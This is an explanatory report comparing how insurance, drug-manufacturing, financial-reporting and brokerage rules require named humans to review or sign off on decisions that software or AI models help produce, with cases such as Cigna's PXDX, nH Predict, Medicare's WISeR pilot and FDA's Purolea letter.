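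SB 1120 and the Washington and Alabama laws also bar insurers from using patient data beyond its intended purpose, a rule that restricts training data rather than denials.

### Cigna's PXDX system

Requiring a physician to decide may have little effect if the physician can decide in a second. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

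Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which it had developed more than a decade earlier and which was much simpler than a language model. Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign fifty.

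At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of physicians' time. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending even five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

A conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay small claims, until PXDX made it worthwhile to refuse them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million.

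One of Dopke's denials concerned Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled them seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

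Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. When patients in California sued in 2023, the company described the system as a standard review similar to other insurers' reviews, according to Healthcare Dive.

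### Whether a 1.2-second sign-off would satisfy the laws

If ProPublica is right that clinicians using PXDX denied claims without opening the patient's file, the system would not meet California's requirement that they consider the patient's history and the doctor's recommendation. It would also not meet Arizona's requirement that the medical director review each denial individually. Arizona has a separate provision for claims that arrive after treatment.

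In Texas, the denial would probably be unlawful even if a physician had spent an hour on it, because the matching software at least partly made the decision. But Cigna could argue that a fixed list does not use "data-based analytics" and so falls outside the definition of an automated decision system.

A rule that only bars insurers from using software as the sole basis for a denial is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because an insurer can cite the physician's click as a second basis. A court might find that a click without any medical judgment adds nothing to the software's result. Georgia's wording is similarly open to dispute over whether someone who approves fifty denials at once has participated in fifty reviews.

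Several of the new laws would not cover PXDX. Washington's and Alabama's rules apply to requests for prior authorization, whereas PXDX dealt with bills for completed care. Alabama's older 1994 law is more permissive. According to Holland & Knight's summary, a reviewer's decision is acceptable under that law if a physician reviewed it or if it followed standards that a physician had approved. An insurer could argue that a physician-approved list meets that test even if no one signs individual denials.

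None of these provisions sets a minimum time per case. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on SB 1120, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), restates the duty to have a competent clinician decide but doesn't specify how closely that person must read the file. A minimum would be easy to enforce but also easy to game, and only experiments with reviewers can show how many more errors longer reviews would catch. Volume is still useful evidence, because a regulator who sees 121,000 denials under one doctor's name has reason to suspect, without examining any of them, that nobody reviewed them individually.

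### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The best-known current lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns a prediction tool rather than a fixed list. It began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

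The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool. In them, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

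UnitedHealth says that the lawsuit has no merit and that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. Even if the tool formally makes no decisions, the alleged target matters, because an employee who may be disciplined for departing from a prediction is poorly placed to exercise independent judgment, whatever title appears on the denial.

The 90 percent error rate mentioned in many posts about the case comes from the plaintiffs. They allege that about 90 percent of appeals succeeded, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed, and the other 9,980 denials would go untested. Patients with strong claims are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower than 90 percent, although it could still be high.

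By late September 2026, according to Potter, the case had survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) notes that in March a judge ordered the company to produce documents about nH Predict. Those documents may show how often staff departed from the tool's predictions. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action, and Cigna is still fighting a case over PXDX.

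The new state laws would generally not have helped Lokken. He was in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. According to RISE Health, federal rules govern these plans, and since 2024 they have required insurers to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient and to have a clinician review denials.

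### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorization until recently. On 1 January 2026, it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Private technology companies review the requests and may use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial.

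The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The clinician who is supposed to check the software therefore works for a company that profits from denials. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tried to offset this incentive. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and it is paid less if its quality scores are poor.

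The first safeguard depends on patients appealing. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of those denials and won more than 80 percent of the appeals. If WISeR appeals followed the same pattern, the companies would keep their payment for about nine in ten denials, including any wrong ones that nobody challenged.

The early months went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records about the programme and published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen (2026) writes for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. A further 800 pages followed in October, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026) in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems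 with Medicare's AI Experiment*.

The October release included warnings from CMS to four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to issue initial decisions within three days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Providers in Washington complained that Virtix Health sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. A clinician may have reviewed those cases, but a patient who receives a blank letter can't tell whether that happened and isn't given any reasons to contest.

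Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. CMS says that clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay and that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that federal officials also argue that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Hanson points out that the letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care.

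Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found significant declines in the services that WISeR covers, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The pilot targets care that CMS considers wasteful, so some decline was intended, but a fall in total use can't show whether patients gave up useless procedures or useful ones. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. A rule that only clinicians may deny care does not protect patients from such delays.

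In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. This suggests that the companies are more than advisers, but it does not show whether a person or software makes each decision. The office also found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it.

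Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to repeal WISeR in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents may use the next spending bill to try again. Otherwise, WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

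## Medicine manufacturing and the release of a batch

The insurance laws mostly don't specify how much a reviewer must know or how to verify later that a review took place. Medicine manufacturing has older and more detailed rules on both points. Companies make medicines in batches, each a quantity from one production run that should be uniform throughout. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a company can test only a sample and must rely on production records for the rest. In the European Union, a batch may not go on sale until a named person with a legally defined education has certified it.

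### The Qualified Person

EU law calls this signer the Qualified Person. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for humans, every manufacturer must have at least one permanently at its disposal. If it has to replace one unexpectedly, it must tell the authorities immediately.

A Qualified Person needs a university degree or equivalent, normally from a course of at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. Candidates also need at least two years' experience of testing medicines at licensed manufacturers, reduced to one year after a five-year degree and six months after a six-year degree. The directive lists the subjects the course must cover, from analytical chemistry to toxicology, but includes neither statistics nor computing, so the credential is weak evidence that someone can judge a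 model.

A member state can suspend a Qualified Person once it opens proceedings against that person for neglecting their duties. A reform of EU pharmaceutical law received final approval in late 2026. It moves the qualification conditions for Qualified Persons to an annex but does not bring "a real relief", according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expects a transition period until 2028, according to its *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

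### What the Qualified Person certifies and may delegate

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), sets out how certification works. GMP is the set of standards for making medicines of consistent quality. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the Qualified Person must ensure that the company made and checked each batch in line with national law, GMP and the product's marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell it.

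Only a few duties are strictly personal. The Qualified Person must make sure that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the certification meets any extra national requirements, and that it is recorded in a register. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years.

Annex 16 lists 21 further responsibilities, including checking that the starting materials meet requirements, that the batch records are complete, and that staff have investigated any problems far enough to support certification. The Qualified Person is responsible for all of these but can delegate the work and rely on the company's quality system. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, he or she "should have on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

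The Qualified Person doesn't have to read every page of a batch record, whereas a California lawyer must personally verify every citation. Annex 16 allows delegation to trained staff and outside companies and does not mention software. A Qualified Person who uses a model to check records would presumably be relying on it as part of the quality system, and would need evidence that it works.

When several sites work on a batch, the Qualified Person who certifies the finished product can share responsibility with others who confirmed earlier steps. Each must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for. Moving the certified batch into saleable stock is a separate step that someone else can perform. The consultancy NSF-DBA, commenting on the revision of Annex 16, called this an important clarification because some national authorities had insisted that the Qualified Person move the batch.

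### The quality unit in the United States

US rules require a quality control unit, usually shortened to quality unit, and have no equivalent of the Qualified Person. Under Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the unit has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. It must also review and approve the production records before the company releases a batch.

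The unit can be a department or a single person, and the company chooses who belongs to it. Members need enough education, training and experience to do their jobs, but no particular degree. US law mainly defines the unit's function, unlike EU law, which defines the person who signs.

The US rules still require each batch record to identify the people who performed and checked every significant step. One person must sign the master production record, the template for every batch of a product, and a second person must independently check and sign it.

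### FDA's warning letter to Purolea

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied these rules to AI in April 2026, in a warning letter to a manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) says this was the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing duties. Earlier letters involving AI dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

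FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) followed an inspection in October 2025. The company told investigators that it had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules. This violated the provision that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. FDA did not object to the use of AI agents in itself.

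FDA separately cited Purolea for "overreliance" on AI. The company had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. FDA said that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for work under the manufacturing rules, any output or recommendation "must be reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit.

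Purolea had many problems besides its use of AI. The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant. The company had released homeopathic drugs without testing them for microbes, had not adequately tested its ingredients, and was selling unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA would have had ample grounds for a letter even if the company had not used AI. The case is therefore poor evidence of how AI performs in an ordinary factory, but better evidence of FDA's legal position that rules written long before language models already require a person to approve what they produce. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an attorney who said the action does not mean the agency is against AI.

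In *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, a post on an industry association's blog, David Hubmayr takes the letter as confirmation that a company cannot delegate the quality unit's accountability to an algorithm. But accountability alone would not have fixed this error, because someone who had never heard of process validation could have read every document carefully and approved them all. The EU's education and experience requirements guard against such ignorance better than the US rule does, since a person with two years in a licensed manufacturer's laboratory would very probably know that companies must validate their processes.

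Purolea stopped making drugs. FDA still required it to explain how it would verify the products already on the market and told it to hire a qualified consultant before restarting.

### Electronic signatures under Part 11

Most factories now keep these records electronically. Part 11 of the same title of US regulations sets the conditions under which FDA accepts an electronic signature in place of a handwritten one.

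Each signature must be unique to one person, and the company may not reassign it or reuse it for anyone else. The company must verify the person's identity before issuing the signature. Signatures that do not rely on biometrics need at least two components, such as a user code and a password, and only their owner may use them. The company must also set up its system so that using someone else's signature would require at least two people to work together.

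A signed record must show, in readable form, the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. Stating the meaning prevents disputes over whether someone approved a result or only wrote it down. The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. A separate audit trail logs when people create, change or delete entries, and a change must not hide the earlier version.

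Under these rules, a company could not program its system to apply a manager's signature whenever a model finds no fault in a batch record, because the manager would not be using the signature. EU law also treats the signatory as a natural person.

Part 11 does not ensure that signers read carefully. After the first signature in a continuous session, the signer needs only one of the signature's two components, so someone could approve fifty records almost as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed denials. An inspector would, however, be able to see from the time stamps how quickly the records were signed.

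### What draft Annex 22 allows

The EU has no final rules specifically on AI in medicine manufacturing. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, published a draft, *Annex 22*, for comment on 7 July 2025. It was still a draft in early November 2026.

The draft's main restrictions apply to critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows a machine learning model in these uses only if the model is static, meaning it does not learn from new data while in use, and deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. An image classifier with frozen settings that sorts vials into "accept" and "reject" would qualify.

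Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for other work, such as drafting training material, if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for making sure the outputs suit their purpose.

A permitted model must pass tests before use. An expert in the manufacturing process sets the acceptance criteria in advance, which must require the model to perform at least as well as the people or equipment it replaces. The company must therefore measure how well its staff do the job now. The company must also test the model on data not used to develop it, and verify the labels on that data to a very high degree of correctness. During testing, the system should record which features of the data led to each decision, so reviewers can check that the model relied on relevant ones. The company should consider having the model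 mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

#### What it asks of human reviewers

Under the draft, a company may test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person, but must then describe that person's responsibility in the document that defines the model's use. The company must monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records of the person's reviews. Depending on the risk and how much the model has been tested, someone may need to check every output.

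None of the insurance laws provides for measuring the reviewer's performance. A drug company that relied on a human check to excuse weak testing would have to show that the check works consistently. These provisions do not apply if the company has tested the model fully, even when a person makes the final decision.

Consistent reviewers can still miss errors that are visible only across many outputs. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that built a tool to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures or conditions, by risk. The client's quality team approved every classification, and each looked plausible. A periodic review then showed that the tool had always rated deviations from one site as medium or low, although some should have been high.

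The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words from its training data, such as "sterile", were missing, the tool gave a lower rating. The team discovered the pattern only by comparing several months of results. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on. This is one consultant's account and gives no error counts, but the mechanism is plausible.

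### A deviation in a batch record

Suppose a company's instructions for making a tablet limit the dryer to 60°C, but the record of one batch shows 66°C for twelve minutes. A static, deterministic model that checks batch records flags the reading.

Whether this use is critical depends on what happens to the records the model does not flag. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 records contain a real deviation. A model with 94 percent sensitivity flags 47 of them and misses three. If its specificity is 90 percent, it also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 records without a deviation, so about a third of its 142 flags are real. If staff open only flagged records, nobody will see the three missed deviations before release. That looks like a direct impact on product quality, so the company should treat the model as critical. If staff used to catch 48 of the 50 by reading every record, the model also fails the test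 of matching the process it replaces.

If people still read every record and the flags only help them, the company has a better argument that the use is not critical. But the draft does not define "direct impact", and an inspector might disagree.

The flag alone does not determine what happens to the batch. Quality staff first compare the flagged entry with the dryer's own data to rule out a recording error. They then open a deviation report, investigate the cause and assess whether the extra heat could have damaged the drug, perhaps with additional tests. The model might suggest a risk rating, which a member of the quality team would accept or change.

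The Qualified Person then decides whether to certify the batch. Annex 16 allows certification despite an unexpected deviation if the materials and product still meet their registered specifications and the company has thoroughly investigated the deviation and corrected its root cause. In the US, the quality unit would approve or reject the batch, and it would also need a written investigation with conclusions and follow-up.

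The completed file should contain the original temperature reading, the deviation report, the assessment of its effect on the product, and the names of the people who approved each part. In the EU, the register also records the certification. A company that reduced the model's testing because people review its output also needs records of those reviews. The draft calls for logging confidence scores during testing but does not expressly require it for each flag in daily use. A careful company would still keep those scores, along with the model's version number, in case it later has to find every batch that a faulty version checked.

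A language model probably could not replace the flagging model where staff rely on the absence of a flag. It is less clear whether a language model could draft the deviation report. The company might call that clerical work, but the Qualified Person relies on the report, and an invented test result in it would damage data integrity.

### Industry's objections and the regulators' response

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. According to GMP-Verlag's *European GMP regulations*, one main theme was that the guidance should not ban particular technologies, such as language models, outright. LifeFactFuture, a Finnish consortium, argued for case-by-case evaluation and against "blanket bans" in *LFF’s Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*.

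The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering objected in more detail in its submission (ISPE, 2025). It asked regulators to allow generative, probabilistic and continuously learning models in critical uses if companies rigorously evaluate them and justify their use based on risk. It also objected to dividing uses into only critical and non-critical, because existing international guidance sorts models into three levels of impact. It warned that cautious companies may apply the strictest rules too widely if "direct impact" is not clearly defined.

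The argument against favoring deterministic models is strong, because a deterministic model can make the same mistake every time and the human process it replaces is not deterministic either. If a company can measure how often a language model errs over many runs, it can compare that rate with its staff's. Continuously learning models are harder to assess this way, because they change after passing the tests.

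ISPE was less persuasive on human review. It complained that the draft could discourage machine learning by requiring a manual check of every output, and suggested automated monitoring that alerts experts to anomalies. But under the draft, checking every output is only a possibility that depends on the risk and the level of testing, and ISPE's replacement wording bases the level of review on the same two factors. Monitoring might have caught the pattern at Bhandari's client, but only if someone had thought to compare the sites.

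Dropping the ban might change little in practice. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that language models would still struggle to meet the draft's other requirements. Manufacturers usually don't know what a commercial model was trained on, so they cannot easily prove that the training data excluded their test data. A model's explanations may be rationalisations after the fact, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true. These last two problems are harder to solve than the first, which looks solvable because the draft lets companies collect test data after training has ended, and factories continually produce new batch records.

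Regulators have moved towards the industry's position without committing to it. At a meeting in February 2026, they said they were in "listening mode" and had no position yet on the points industry had raised (EMA, 2026). In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell that the drafters would consider basing the rules on a model's impact and how companies can reduce its risks, rather than on whether the model is deterministic (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026).

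EMA then held a two-day workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions it put to experts, including how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain fabricated data, and how much human oversight companies would still need with guardrails in place. EMA also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

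In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but by June its *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027. If the final version does allow language models in critical work, Qualified Persons will have to decide how far they can rely on the models, because the directive will still require a Qualified Person to certify every batch.

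## Financial statements, customer communications and named approvers

A Qualified Person who certifies a batch of tablets relies on other people's checks. The chief executive of a listed company relies on others even more, because annual accounts can summarise millions of transactions. US law still requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify the accounts and take responsibility for the system that produced the figures.

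### What executives certify under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Sections 302 and 906 each require a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the annual and quarterly reports that the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

Under section 302, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report. They also certify that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and its financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results.

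The rest of the section 302 certification covers work the officers must do before signing. They take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve large payments. They must design these controls or supervise their design, and evaluate whether the company's procedures bring important information to their attention. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or others with a significant role in them. SEC rules prescribe the certification's wording and do not let anyone else sign for the officers under a power of attorney.

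An officer can therefore sign accounts without checking each entry, even if a model helped to prepare them. But if the model sorts invoices or calculates lease costs, it becomes part of the controls. If nobody had tested the model, an officer who signed would struggle to defend the certification, even if the figures turned out to be right.

Section 906 is part of federal criminal law. According to CustomsMobile's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, which reproduces the text, the officers' written statement must certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. For an officer who does so wilfully, the maximums are $5 million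 and 20 years.

The statement contains no "to my knowledge", but to convict an executive, prosecutors must prove that the executive knew it was false, which can be difficult. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though former finance chiefs who had admitted to the fraud testified against him. An executive who honestly trusts a faulty model lacks the knowledge that section 906 requires. The threat of prison therefore applies mainly to fraud, and careless automation is more likely to lead to a civil case over weak controls.

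### Who signs the audit

An outside auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated. In the United States, the audit firm signs the opinion in its own name. Since 2017, firms have also had to file a form with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of listed companies. The form names the engagement partner, who leads the audit, and gives an ID number that investors can use to find the partner's other audits. The PCAOB had considered making partners sign the opinion themselves, but many firms objected that this would increase partners' personal liability.

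In the United Kingdom, the partner in charge of an audit, whom the Companies Act 2006 calls the senior statutory auditor, signs the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. Under the Act, being named does not add to the partner's civil liability. But an auditor who knowingly or recklessly causes the report to include something materially misleading commits a crime. Recklessness is easier to prove than the knowledge required by section 906 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and it might cover a partner who ignored obvious signs that an AI tool was unreliable.

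India also requires a personal signature. If a firm is the auditor, only a partner who is a chartered accountant may sign. The partner adds a membership number and a document number that anyone can check with the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India.

Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, use the audit as an example of work that stays human because of the law. They write that AI can draft the numbers, but only a human chartered accountant can certify the statements. They list the AI capability needed to change this as "irrelevant". They put accountants' bookkeeping in the opposite category, where AI does most of the routine work and the accountant mainly validates it. Their examples are illustrative rather than a survey, but the combination is plausible and could leave accountants signing for work they no longer learn to do as juniors.

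### AI-produced audit evidence

Audit regulators have mostly applied existing standards to AI. Auditors must still obtain enough reliable evidence to support their opinion, whatever tool they use. PCAOB amendments on technology-assisted analysis apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 accounts are the first they cover. Software can now test every transaction in a ledger instead of a sample, and the amendments clarify what auditors must do about the items it flags. They also require auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outsiders and gave to the auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. The amendments cover data analysis in general and set no accuracy test for language models.

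The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance in June 2025 on how auditors should document their use of AI. It also reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools. The firms had processes for approving tools before use but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A partner could therefore have no figures on how often a tool missed misstatements, yet still confirm that the firm had approved it. The EU's draft Annex 22 would require a medicine manufacturer to have comparable figures.

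Suppose a model reads 5,000 leases and lists the payments due under each. The leases are the evidence, and a partner who reads only the list cannot tell whether the model missed a renewal clause. Someone on the audit team has to compare at least some of the entries with the leases.

### FINRA's rule on principal approval

Brokerage firms send customers far more documents than a company files with the SEC. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight, requires a registered principal to approve some of these documents one by one. A registered principal is a supervisor who has passed a qualifying examination.

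The approver's qualifying examination must cover the product. According to FINRA's FAQ, a principal qualified only in mutual funds and variable insurance products may not approve material about a business development company, a type of fund that lends to businesses. Few of the insurance laws match the reviewer to the case this closely.

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* divides written communications into three categories:

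- A retail communication reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A principal must approve it before use, with some exceptions.
- Correspondence reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. The firm must supervise it but need not review every item in advance.
- An institutional communication goes only to institutions such as governments and large pension plans. The firm needs written procedures for a principal's review, which may take place afterward.

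The main exceptions to prior approval of retail communications are posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither contain a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm supervises these like correspondence. All communications must be fair, balanced and not misleading, whether or not anyone approves them first.

The firm must record the approving principal's name and the date. If no principal approved a retail communication before use, the firm must instead record who prepared or distributed it. When a model writes the text, the firm presumably has to name the employee who sent it or ran the system.

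Under Rule 3110, which covers supervising correspondence, a firm's written procedures should also identify the specific individuals responsible for each review, according to FINRA's *Supervision*. Those individuals may delegate parts of the work to unregistered staff but remain responsible for it, as Smarsh's *FINRA Rule 3110.08* explains.

### Chatbots and agents that write to customers

FINRA has no separate approval rule for AI. Under its May 2024 guidance, chatbot messages may fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. If a chatbot recommends an investment to a retail customer, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest also requires the firm to act in the customer's best interest.

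Agents raise a further problem because they can act as well as write. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post, senior FINRA official Ruppert describes conversational agents that carry out customers' requests using several of a firm's systems. He notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. Rule 2210 covers what such an agent writes to a customer, but not a transfer it makes during the same conversation.

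FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop" and how to track what agents do. It also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use.

FINRA published its report for 2027 on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The suggested safeguards for agents now include clear authority to shut them down and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. An agent with these limits could tell a customer that a payment had failed but could not send it again. Firms are not required to adopt the safeguards, and some may resist them, since Ruppert had listed agents that execute trades among the types the industry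 was beginning to explore.

### Ten thousand messages a day

A principal may have to approve a broker's written message before it is sent, depending on who receives it and what it contains. The same requirements apply whether a person or an AI model wrote the message.

| Messages per day | Category | Approval before use? | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 balance alerts and order confirmations, each about one customer's account | Correspondence | No | Rules 2210(b)(2) and 3110 |
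| 2,500 chatbot replies, each written for one customer | Correspondence | No | Rules 2210(b)(2) and 3110 |
| 2,000 copies of a market summary that promotes nothing | Retail communication | No | Exception in Rule 2210(b)(1)(D)(iii) |
| 1,000 copies of an email promoting a mutual fund | Retail communication | Yes, once for the shared text | Rule 2210(b)(1)(A) |
| 500 copies of a bond commentary for large pension plans | Institutional communication | No, if the firm's procedures allow later review | Rule 2210(b)(3) |

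A principal has to approve only the fund email in advance. The firm must also file it with FINRA within ten business days of first use, because it promotes a specific fund. The firm may review samples of the other 9,000 messages, provided it trains its staff in the procedures and checks that they follow them.

A random sample alone is not enough for correspondence, because the firm's procedures must also identify complaints, customers' instructions, and subjects that the rules require someone to review. The firm would probably run software over all 2,500 chatbot conversations, then have people read the flagged conversations and a random sample.

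Random samples find common errors quickly but can miss rare ones for days. If 1 percent of the chatbot's 2,500 daily replies are misleading, it sends 25 misleading replies a day. A reviewer who reads 50 random replies a day has a chance of about 1 − 0.99^50, or 39 percent, of seeing at least one on the first day. After five days the chance is about 92 percent, but by then customers have received 125 misleading replies.

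#### Personalised versions of one message

The example is harder to classify if the model rewrites the fund email for each of the 1,000 customers. The firm could argue that it has sent 1,000 pieces of correspondence, none of which needs approval in advance. FINRA could answer that this is one retail communication in 1,000 versions. The definitions in Rule 2210 do not specify how different two messages must be to count separately. The same question arises if a chatbot gives nearly the same sales pitch to 26 customers in a month.

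At two minutes each, approving 1,000 versions of an email each day would take a principal more than 33 hours. It would be more practical for the principal to approve a template and for the firm to prevent the model from changing any claim about the fund. Similarly, FINRA does not require a firm to refile a template if the firm only updates statistics or adds certain factual details, such as a description of past market events.

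### FINRA's proposal to relax approval

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposed to end the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures that determine, based on risk, which categories need approval. The factors include the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the message, and whether the message contains a recommendation or performance data. Firms could also consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate an AI tool. A principal would still have to approve every research report for retail investors.

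FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason for the change. Some firms also want to use AI to review or approve communications, which is hard to reconcile with a rule requiring a principal to approve each one. FINRA accepts that generative AI can be part of a firm's supervision if the firm vets, tests and monitors it.

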